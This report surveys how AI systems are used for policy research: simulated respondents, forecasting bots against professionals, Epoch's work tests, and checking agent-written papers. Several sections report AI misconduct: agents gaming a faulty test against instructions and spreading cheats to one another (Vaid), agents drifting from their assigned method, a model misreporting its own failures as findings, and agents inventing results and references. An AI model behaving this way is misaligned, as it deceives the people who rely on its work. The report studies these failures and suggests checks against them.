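Simulated respondents are most useful where real people will answer afterwards, because a mistake then does little harm. A survey team can use them to find ambiguous wording, suggest missing answer options and test whether its analysis code runs. They are worse at revealing what people don't understand. The digital twins in the studies by Peng and colleagues tended to answer factual questions perfectly, so they would probably correctly answer a question about marginal tax rates that confuses many people. A pilot with a few dozen real people is still necessary.

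Researchers might also use simulations to decide which of several policy messages to test first. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulated and human effects correlated at about 0.9, though the simulated effects were far too large. Five experiments are too few to show that this correlation holds in general, so a team should also test some of the low-ranked messages on people.

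AI interviews can support more of the research, especially finding out which reasons people give and which problems officials have overlooked. Researchers can then survey a random sample to measure how common each reason is. Many governments already receive more free-text responses than their staff can easily read. Using AI to analyse public consultations raises similar questions about who chose to respond.

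The evidence does not yet support using simulated respondents to estimate public support for a new law, predict how a minority will react or work out how people will respond to a financial incentive. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different skills assess Canada's national AI strategy. Officials can use such an exercise to find objections to raise in real interviews, but not to estimate how many Canadians hold them. It also doesn't count as public consultation.

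## Forecasting and strategy research

Forecasting and strategy research deal with questions that no dataset can settle, such as whether the United States and China will sign an AI treaty by 2030, or what a ministry should do if they don't. By contrast, researchers can use payroll records to study what a minimum wage did to jobs, or a survey to measure support for a levy. People can score a forecast about the treaty once they know whether it was signed in time. Advice to the ministry is much harder to score, because nobody sees what would have followed from different advice.

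### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing may have judged the odds correctly even if it fails. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, using a formula called a scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

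| Forecast | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The bolder forecaster does better whenever the bill passes but worse on average. For a true chance p and a forecast q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. Forecasters gain nothing on average by exaggerating, so a developer can train a model on the score without teaching it to bluff.

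A forecasting score is hard to judge without other forecasters' scores on the same questions. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people whose past forecasts rank among the most accurate. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 on a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute, while GPT-4.5 had 0.101. A forecaster whose stated probabilities were always correct would get those scores by giving the likelier outcome a probability of about 91% and 89%, respectively.

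### Bots against professionals in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

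On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability each side gave to what happened, and multiplies the difference between the two logarithms by 100. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into a probability.

| Season | Bot team's points per question against the professionals | Bots' probability for the actual outcome if the professionals gave it 50% |
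|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The further change by summer was too small to distinguish from chance.

The best people still did better than the best single bots. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a ministry that averaged every forecast it could buy would do much worse than one that found the ten best bots. But a ministry would have to pick those bots before seeing the results. In spring, Metaculus used the bots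 that finished at the top of its leaderboard, so its bot team may look somewhat better than one a buyer could have assembled in advance.

Other evidence supports this. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), though by then he was working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP later reported that AI systems finished first and second, and that no AI had won the contest before.

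Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reached a similar conclusion on the institute's own test. But some of the test's questions give forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster improved on that price. Among forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after an adjustment for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median came close but did not beat it either. A model can therefore do well on those questions by copying the market price, but this would not help a ministry with a question about a treaty that has no prediction market.

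Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity. *Not So Fast* describes a question about the US central bank on which the company's superforecasters barely reacted to prominent news and were right, whereas a model that follows market prices would have moved with the market. The company also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by the summer results. Its other objection, that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, still stands.

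### Rare events decades away

*FutureEval Spring Results* gives two typical questions: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. A bot can answer them fairly well from past deliveries, recent news and the usual pace of company filings.

A foundation might ask whether a small group will use AI to seize a government within 20 years. There are no close precedents to count, and the technology and the laws will both have changed long before the deadline. A developer who trains a forecasting bot on quarterly questions also learns where it went wrong four times a year, but would have to wait 20 years for the first correction if the bot were trained on 20-year questions.

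Scores are also poor at distinguishing good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose the true chance of each of many disasters is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. The better forecaster's average advantage is only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions. Yet a foundation that believed the 3% figure would expect three times as much harm and might give the problem three times as much money.

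Nobody has scored human superforecasters on hundreds of 20-year questions about AI either, so the Metaculus results provide little evidence about whether people or bots are better at such work. A funder can get some feedback sooner by asking bots to forecast early signs, such as whether two governments will exchange technical inspectors by next year. Those forecasts can be scored, but how much each sign should change the 20-year forecast remains a matter of judgment.

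### From a forecast to a decision

A government deciding whether to adopt a policy wants to forecast what will happen if it does and what will happen if it doesn't. Only one of these forecasts can be scored against the outcome, because the government will either adopt the policy or not.

Even accurate forecasts can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a new kind of AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and officials who see warning signs tend to require developers to have a licence.

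| | Accident risk without licensing | Accident risk with licensing | Chance that officials require licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technology | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Fairly safe technology | 5% | 3% | 10% |

Licensing lowers the risk in both rows. But officials mostly require licences when the technology is dangerous, so accidents happen in about 18% of cases with licensing and 10% of cases without. A bot that forecast these rates would earn an excellent score, but a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that licensing causes accidents. To advise the minister, an analyst has to work out what would happen if officials imposed licensing regardless of the warning signs. Evaluators face the same problem when they look for a fair comparison group.

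The choice also depends on what the government values. Two ministers could accept the same forecasts and still disagree because one cares more about the benefits that licensing would delay. Strategy research has to cover all of this work, including thinking of options nobody has proposed.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

No platform tests strategy research the way Metaculus tests forecasting. The closest available test comes from Epoch AI, which gave models tasks that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round published in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without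 human help.

Epoch graded the models' outputs against the list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this isn't the same as doing 65% of the job, because a model may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

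In November, Epoch published results for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An institute choosing between them by benchmark scores would have missed this 17-point difference on real work.

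The faults were worst in the work most like strategy research. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A policy agent could make a similar mistake by treating a gap in a treaty database as evidence that states rarely cheat.

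Epoch's test is small, and its tasks concern trends in AI, not what a government should do. A researcher who stepped in after the first draft would get better results than a model working alone, and the models are improving quickly. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

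### Why conceptual work may lag

Conceptual work may lag because, as Cotra points out, developers can train a model on readers' approval of a white paper but not on whether its plan works.

Choosing among plans can be expensive when ratings are a poor guide to what works. Suppose an institute has agents write 1,000 plans at $64 each and keeps the one that readers rate highest. If the ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with how well the plans would work, and both follow a bell curve, the winning plan will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in the ratings but only about one above average in how well it works. With a perfect test of what works, the institute could do as well by writing four plans and keeping the best, which would cost $256 instead of $64,000.

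Hobbhahn's complaint that models don't try hard on conceptual questions fits this explanation, since a model rarely rewarded for deeper answers is less likely to give them. But he was describing the models available when he wrote, and such judgments can become outdated within months.

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed argues that AI systems become good at whatever they can practise, but that for most tasks the necessary data don't exist. The internet holds an enormous record of programming, because a program is itself text, but for negotiation it mostly holds descriptions and advice. Training on those, he writes, is like trying to teach a chess program with commentary instead of games. As an example, he says that Claude can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't much good at playing it.

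Reed thinks simulated practice wouldn't solve the problem, because developers can't tell whether a simulation is realistic without evidence from the real task. He also thinks some of that evidence doesn't exist until people act. For example, a foreign ministry may find out which inspection terms it would accept only during the talks. On this view, AI systems will get good at policy work after governments have used them for it and let developers see what happened, which many ministries would refuse to do.

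Reed admits that his claims are bombastic and partly guesses. He is arguing against the idea that automating AI research would soon produce superintelligence, not about governance research in particular. Lack of feedback also can't be the whole explanation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which agents tried to discover a new training technique and could measure their progress by running experiments. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had made with a technique the models had never seen, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Current models seem to struggle to come up with good ideas even when they can test them.

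### The case that it is easier than people think

Ozzie Gooen builds software for forecasting and estimation at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he argues that people overestimate how hard it would be to make an AI system whose strategic judgment they could trust. He says the writers and forecasters his own community trusts most work mainly from public information, and that their advantage is careful analysis, which he thinks software can reproduce. He also thinks human strategists are easier to compete with than they seem. By his account, most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and companies choose them for many other skills.

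Gooen's answer to the feedback problem has two parts. Models have become better at writing code that is simple, well documented and easy to maintain, even though no automatic test fully measures those qualities. And strategic ability can be tested in several indirect ways:

- Ask the system to predict what a particular expert would conclude after thinking a question through.
- Have it play complicated strategy games, such as Civilization 5.
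- Score its forecasts.
- Check its arguments for contradictions and factual errors, and its calculations for mistakes.

A commenter on the essay suggests another test, in which people record a system's advice today and agree to have it graded in ten years by the most trusted AI evaluator then available. This would work well for advice on AI treaties, but developers would have no score to train on until then.

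Recent results on games partly support each side. According to Mantell and Stewart, leading models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models also had some success with a sequel released in 2026. They would have read much less about it, so they weren't relying only on old advice. But both games have fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, and neither requires players to infer the goals of actors such as foreign governments.

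The forecasting results don't settle the disagreement either. Gooen can point out that bots nearly matched professionals at a task many people thought required human judgment, but Reed can reply that forecasters have thousands of resolved questions to practise on. A better test would be to give people and AI systems the same strategic problem from an unpublished historical file, ask both for advice, and have specialists compare the advice with what the officials involved learned later. Specialists would still disagree about what would have happened under other decisions, but they could see which adviser had noticed the facts that turned out to matter.

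Gooen is less optimistic about what good analysis would achieve. He thinks that popular intellectuals often succeed through marketing, and that people often make bad decisions because of conflicts of interest or stubbornness, even after someone has recommended the right course. He guesses that a company whose overall strategy improved by 20% might increase its profits by only 0.5%. His view is close to the complaint that AI governance needs advocates more than papers. Gooen still favours building such systems, partly because he expects them to improve gradually, which would give people time to learn when to trust them.

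### Forecasts, scenarios and open sources on demand

Forethought has sketched three tools that would make this kind of analysis available to anyone. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes them as follows:

- "Ambient superforecasting" would answer a question about the future as easily as a search engine, with a probability as good as a superforecaster's.
- "Scenario planning on tap" would describe plausible consequences of a decision and let the user change an assumption to see what follows.
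- "Automated OSINT" would provide professional political analysis from open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can legally obtain, and make it obvious when someone acts in their own interest.

An early form of the forecasting tool already exists. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen all produce AI forecasts, and Alexander tried FutureSearch's for his article. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, publishes forecasts from all three companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers search the systems' reasons and filter the questions by how far ahead they look. An official can therefore examine the argument for a probability before relying on it. It is still unknown whether these forecasts are as good as a superforecaster's on questions with distant deadlines.

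Existing systems could carry out parts of the other two designs. S-Researcher's simulated societies could supply scenarios, though its errors in effect size would carry over into them. An agent with web search can compare a minister's promises with the public record, though a false accusation could do real damage. Forethought's announcement of a system called "Deep Thought" is satire, so it does not show that anyone has built an AI strategist.

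One reader of Forethought's sketches suggested combining forecasts with scenarios, which would be useful because a detailed scenario tends to sound more likely than it is. If a story about a treaty has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true. A tool that showed the probability beside each step would make this easier to notice.

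Another reader, who has worked in strategic foresight, thought that automating scenario planning would probably lose its main benefit, which is that officials spend a few hours in a room thinking about the future together, even if they never read the finished scenarios. Officials who receive scenarios from a computer may lose practice at imagining others, and people with relevant unwritten knowledge may never be asked for it. A department could avoid some of this by having officials write their own scenarios first, then using the agents to look for consequences they had missed.

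## Checking results at the speed they are produced

Agents now write policy evaluations faster than people can read them, but somebody still has to work out whether each one is right. Evaluations can't be scored against later events, the way Metaculus can score a thousand forecasts without anyone reading them.

### How the backlog builds up

The best-documented backlog comes from theoretical science. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field, some literature and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs for 45 potential papers, mostly in optimisation theory, and 8 proposals for laboratory research. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, though the same use would have cost more than $15,000 over four weeks at the developers' per-token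 prices.

At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check all 53 items. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too few for a full draft. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have reviewed. This makes the backlog harder to deal with, because much of it may be sound work that they shouldn't discard but that nobody can safely use yet.

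Other scientists report a milder version of the problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Most of the survey's researchers work for Google, which sells AI models.

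Scientists question only some of what a model gives them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, though they may have checked other answers outside the chat. The volume of policy research could also rise much further, since Anthropic finds that only 20% of social scientists have adopted coding agents. Adopters post more working papers than their peers, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

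*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between how much science produces and how much people can check. Using a simple extrapolation, it projects that the gap will grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. This assumes that people's capacity to check stays constant and that the gap doubles each time the length of tasks agents can complete doubles. Both assumptions are uncertain, particularly since AI can do some of the checking.

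An unread paper does little harm until somebody builds on it, a problem that *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) calls "verification debt". Suppose one agent estimates the effect of a hiring subsidy, a second puts the estimate into a budget model, and a third writes a briefing from the model. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 73%.

### Auditing 50 papers out of 1,000

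Suppose a programme has 1,000 papers and a researcher needs eight hours to check one. Checking them all takes 8,000 hours and costs about $650,000 at the salary assumed earlier. A random audit of 50 papers takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and costs $32,500.

The audit gives an estimate of the error rate in the other 950 papers, but a rough one.

| Papers with a serious error in the audit | Best estimate for the whole batch | 95% interval |
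|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 18% to 45% |

Even if the audit finds nothing wrong, the batch could contain about 70 bad papers. To be 95% confident that it contained fewer than ten, the programme would have to check about 260 papers and find nothing wrong.

An official also can't learn from an audit which of the unread papers to avoid. If 10% of them are wrong and she relies on ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong. A ministry could accept a 10% error rate in a list of programmes to study further, but probably not in a list of programmes to abolish.

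Auditors also miss errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript. If the auditors in this example noticed only a third of the bad papers, the five they found would imply about 15 in the sample, an error rate of 30%. An auditor with a full day and access to the code ought to do better. The programme can measure how many errors its auditors catch by planting known errors in a few of the papers it sends them.

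Gusev and Bernal Neira want research fields to publish these error rates and repeat the audits whenever the models change. A field would accept a given kind of result without human review only while audits showed that AI reviewers judged it at least as well as people did. A governance programme could apply the same rule separately to each kind of result. It might soon trust the agents on comparisons of bills, but it probably shouldn't yet trust them on estimates of a policy's effect.

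### Running the code again

It takes much less work to check whether a paper's data and code produce its reported numbers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the original materials from 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code got 93.4% right and Codex 62.1%.

The rates for whole papers were lower, at 78.0% and 35.8%, because one wrong result was enough to fail a paper. If a paper has four results and an agent has a 93.4% chance of getting each one right, it gets all four right about 76% of the time. Codex often failed because software was missing or because file paths existed only on the original researcher's computer. Both agents used models from early 2026, so current ones may do better. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs,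 so the rates measure the agents' skill, not how much of social science is reproducible.

The test included ten tasks that were impossible to complete because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time. But when they were also given the published paper, Claude Code recognised it in only 63% of attempts and Codex in 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the paper. A programme should therefore keep the paper away from the agent that reruns its code, even though access to the paper slightly improved performance on the other tasks.

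A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported numbers, but the analysis may still answer the wrong question. In Hall's update of the mail-voting study, the code still ran without errors after California's new law had removed the study's comparison group.

### Choosing which results to show

Selective reporting means running many analyses and reporting only those with favourable results. Suppose a policy had no effect and an agent analyses it in 20 independent ways. If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the agent has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one statistically significant effect. If the paper presents only an analysis that found one, its code will still run and its table will still be correct.

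An agent can also choose the theory after seeing the result. Penn State describes an experiment in which researchers took 95 patterns from a data-mining exercise in finance and had Claude Opus 4.1 write four papers about each. Each of the four explained the same result with a different hypothesis. A reader of only one of the 380 papers would have seen no sign of the other three explanations.

The economist Scott Cunningham has examined APE's papers for this problem. According to Digital Humanities Now, he used Claude Code to extract 651 of them and had OpenAI's models analyse them all. He was mainly interested in the rhetoric that agents treat as expected of such a paper.

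Economists usually look for selective reporting by counting how many results fall on each side of the threshold for statistical significance. If 40 estimates fall just short of it and 90 fall just beyond it, somebody has probably been choosing which results to report. The method can detect selective reporting in a large batch of papers, but it can't identify which papers are affected. It can also miss an agent that always reports the largest of many estimates, since those may land well beyond the threshold. To detect that, an auditor would need a record of the analyses the agent discarded.

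### A complete log and a hidden test

Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested a way to keep that record. The agent works with four files: instructions, one script it may edit, a scoring program it may not change, and a log of every attempt. After the search ends, the researcher scores the winning script once, on data the agent has never had.

Shin asked agents for a better way to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three separate searches made 661 attempts using forecasts up to 2016, and he then tested each winner on 2017 to 2025. The table compares each winner's typical error with that of a simple average of the forecasts.

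| Search | Attempts | Error on the data the agent searched | Error on the hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

The third search looked better than the first before the hidden test. Even the two methods that held up in that test kept only about two-fifths of their apparent improvement. The hidden period has 36 quarters, too few to rule out luck in either case.

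Shin told the agents not to combine the original method with others, but also encouraged radical approaches if progress stalled. The logs showed, as the scores could not, that all three searches eventually drifted away from the method he had asked them to tune. He also warns that the model may already contain information about the hidden data, since its training may have covered some of the same years.

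Policy evaluators often have too little data to hold some back for testing. If a law affected 30 counties, holding back half of them raises the standard error of the main estimate by about 40%. Evaluators can sometimes hold back a later year or another state instead. When they can't, readers can still use a complete log of the agent's estimates to check whether the published one was typical.

### LLM judges against experts

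None of these checks shows whether a paper's question is useful or its comparison is fair. That takes judgment, which an LLM judge provides for far less than a researcher's daily rate.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of working papers, has designed a comparison between GPT-5 Pro and human experts. Usually two specialists rate each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, including its methods and its evidence, and give a range for each rating. GPT-5 Pro gets the same paper and almost the same instructions. The specialists' disagreements give a baseline for judging the model. If two specialists typically differ by 15 points, nobody should expect a model to match either one more closely than that.

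Agreement with experts could still overstate a judge's ability. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, so a model's training data may include some of them. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the researchers' names and reputations, but people often fail to do this, and a model may too.

Results from computer science are discouraging. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an AI reviewer on 200 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviewer gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. Human reviewers gave them averages of 6.54 and 5.02. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

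The AI reviewer would still be a weak filter. Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and concluded that it favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. The conference accepts about 32% of all submissions. At that rate, it would accept 41% of the papers that passed the AI reviewer.

Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

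n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth only 2.3. Models from different developers should share fewer mistakes, which is a good reason for APE to use several companies' models as reviewers.

### Letting reviewers open the files

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when AI reviewers can inspect the work behind a paper. Three agents wrote 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. The AI reviewer from the conference test scored each paper from the manuscript alone, and then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper and its files for invented results and references.

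| Agent | Score from the manuscript | Score with code and logs | Results that did not match the files | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% of papers | 36% of papers |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored half a point higher than Codex's and slightly higher than the average human submission. Most of the lead over Codex disappeared once reviewers could also see the files. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. The agents used models from early 2026 or before, so the rates of invention are probably out of date, but a programme should still require every paper to come with its code, data and logs, and should give them to whoever reviews it.

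The programme can then use cheap checks to choose which papers people review. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers are bad, and reruns and AI reviewers together flag 60 of the bad papers and 90 of the good ones. If people check the 150 flagged papers and catch every error in them, they remove 60 bad papers, compared with about 15 if they checked 150 papers chosen at random. About 4% of the remaining papers are still bad. The programme should also have people check 50 unflagged papers to learn what the cheap checks miss. Checking these 200 papers takes 1,600 hours and costs $130,000, which is a fifth of the cost of having people check all 1,000 but twice the cost of the computation.

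### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work on a shared project can usually read one another's files, so they can copy one another's bad practices. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone did so anyway, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

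Agents can learn to cheat from work that a reviewer has rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated as well.

Vaid's other experiments point to some precautions:

- **Remove rejected work from the shared record.** Most agents copied a cheat even when its label said "rejected".
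- **Start each task with a fresh agent.** After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.
- **Post warnings early.** With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. A warning worked much less well after the record had marked the cheat as accepted.
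- **Be careful how the instructions describe success.** Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a programme should test models in its own setting.

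All of these tasks involved programming, and nobody has shown that an agent will copy a colleague's convenient choice of control group in the same way. But existing designs could allow such shortcuts to spread. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, agents revised their reports after reading the five with the highest ratings. If one of those five had contained a shortcut that the raters missed, 150 agents would have seen it in a report marked as good. Showing agents only the criticisms of their own drafts would avoid this.

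Vaid mainly tested agents that produce work, so it is less clear what exposure does to agents that review it. A reviewer that reads several weak papers marked "accepted" might lower its standard too. Until someone tests this, it is safest to give each reviewer only the paper, its files and the rules.

### Two failures in policy work

In July 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, estimated that AI could help with more than 40% of public-sector workers' tasks. It got this figure by having GPT-4 judge which of the thousands of work tasks in a database AI could perform. Michael Veale, who studies technology law at University College London, ridiculed the study for asking ChatGPT a question that needed evidence from real workplaces.

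The institute had been open about its method, which had a precedent. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues had also used GPT-4 to rate how much language models could speed up tasks, but they had people rate the tasks too and compared the results. That comparison shows how far the model's ratings differ from people's, but not whether either set is right, because a person reading the phrase "assess benefit claims" may know little about how a benefits office works. Veale's objection therefore applies to any estimate made only from task descriptions. A better check would be to pick 50 tasks at random, try the software on them in real offices, and use the results to correct the model's ratings.

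In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book and named one of his colleagues as the author. In October the Associated Press reported that it contained other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

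The original version listed 141 references. Spending two minutes looking up each one would have taken less than five hours, and an agent with web search could have done most of it. Neither the firm nor the department caught the problem before publication.

The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a flawed and originally undisclosed method. To settle the dispute, the department would need someone to trace each recommendation back to its evidence, because replacing the references is not enough. That tracing takes much longer than looking up a book.

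## Programmes running by the end of 2026 and who uses their results

By the end of 2026, AI companies and foundations had promised more than $450 million to study and prepare for AI's effects on society, but nearly all of that money pays for work by people. The programmes in which AI systems do the research are small, and none described here spends close to $100 million on AI labour. Governments have begun to use AI analysis, mostly to sort what the public tells them.

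### Large funds that pay people

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest commitment. In May 2026 it promised an initial $250 million for grants, partnerships and its own work on the future of the economy. Siddarth and Zaremba say in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the money will go towards measuring how AI changes jobs and incomes, helping workers through the disruption, and designing new ways to share the gains, such as public wealth funds. They are particularly interested in economic simulations with many AI agents, which would count as AI labour. If a tenth of the fund went to such simulations, that $25 million would be the largest sum for AI labour in any of these programmes. They planned to announce their first initiatives later in the year, but the latest news on the Foundation's home page at the start of October included none.

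Anthropic followed in July with $200 million for outside research, described in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). It wants to fund large randomised trials and pilots of policies such as longer unemployment insurance, guaranteed jobs and accounts that give every citizen a share in AI companies' growth. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands its best retraining programmes to find out whether they would cope with mass job losses. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can support roughly 7 to 40 projects. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million.

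A year earlier, Anthropic took a different approach, offering academics $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus $5,000 in API credits (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company says it found it hard to manage many small grants. Coefficient Giving is also short of grantmakers' time.

It makes sense to spend this money on people, since AI agents can't employ a thousand people in a jobs pilot or persuade a state to change its unemployment rules. Anthropic prefers partners that will publish findings at key milestones, before the final paper, so that others can act on them sooner.

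Two smaller programmes also fund people. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on making sure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) stresses that this money is not for developing new AI tools. In September, Humanity AI, a joint initiative of philanthropic funders, opened a $10 million call for American nonprofits whose communities want a say in how AI is built and governed (*Open Call for Grants*, 2026).

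### Credits for policy researchers

OpenAI also funds policy research directly, separately from its foundation. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 applications. They share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits for OpenAI's models. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the recipients, including the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Centre for European Policy Studies. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute are also recipients and are running a joint commission on AI and work.

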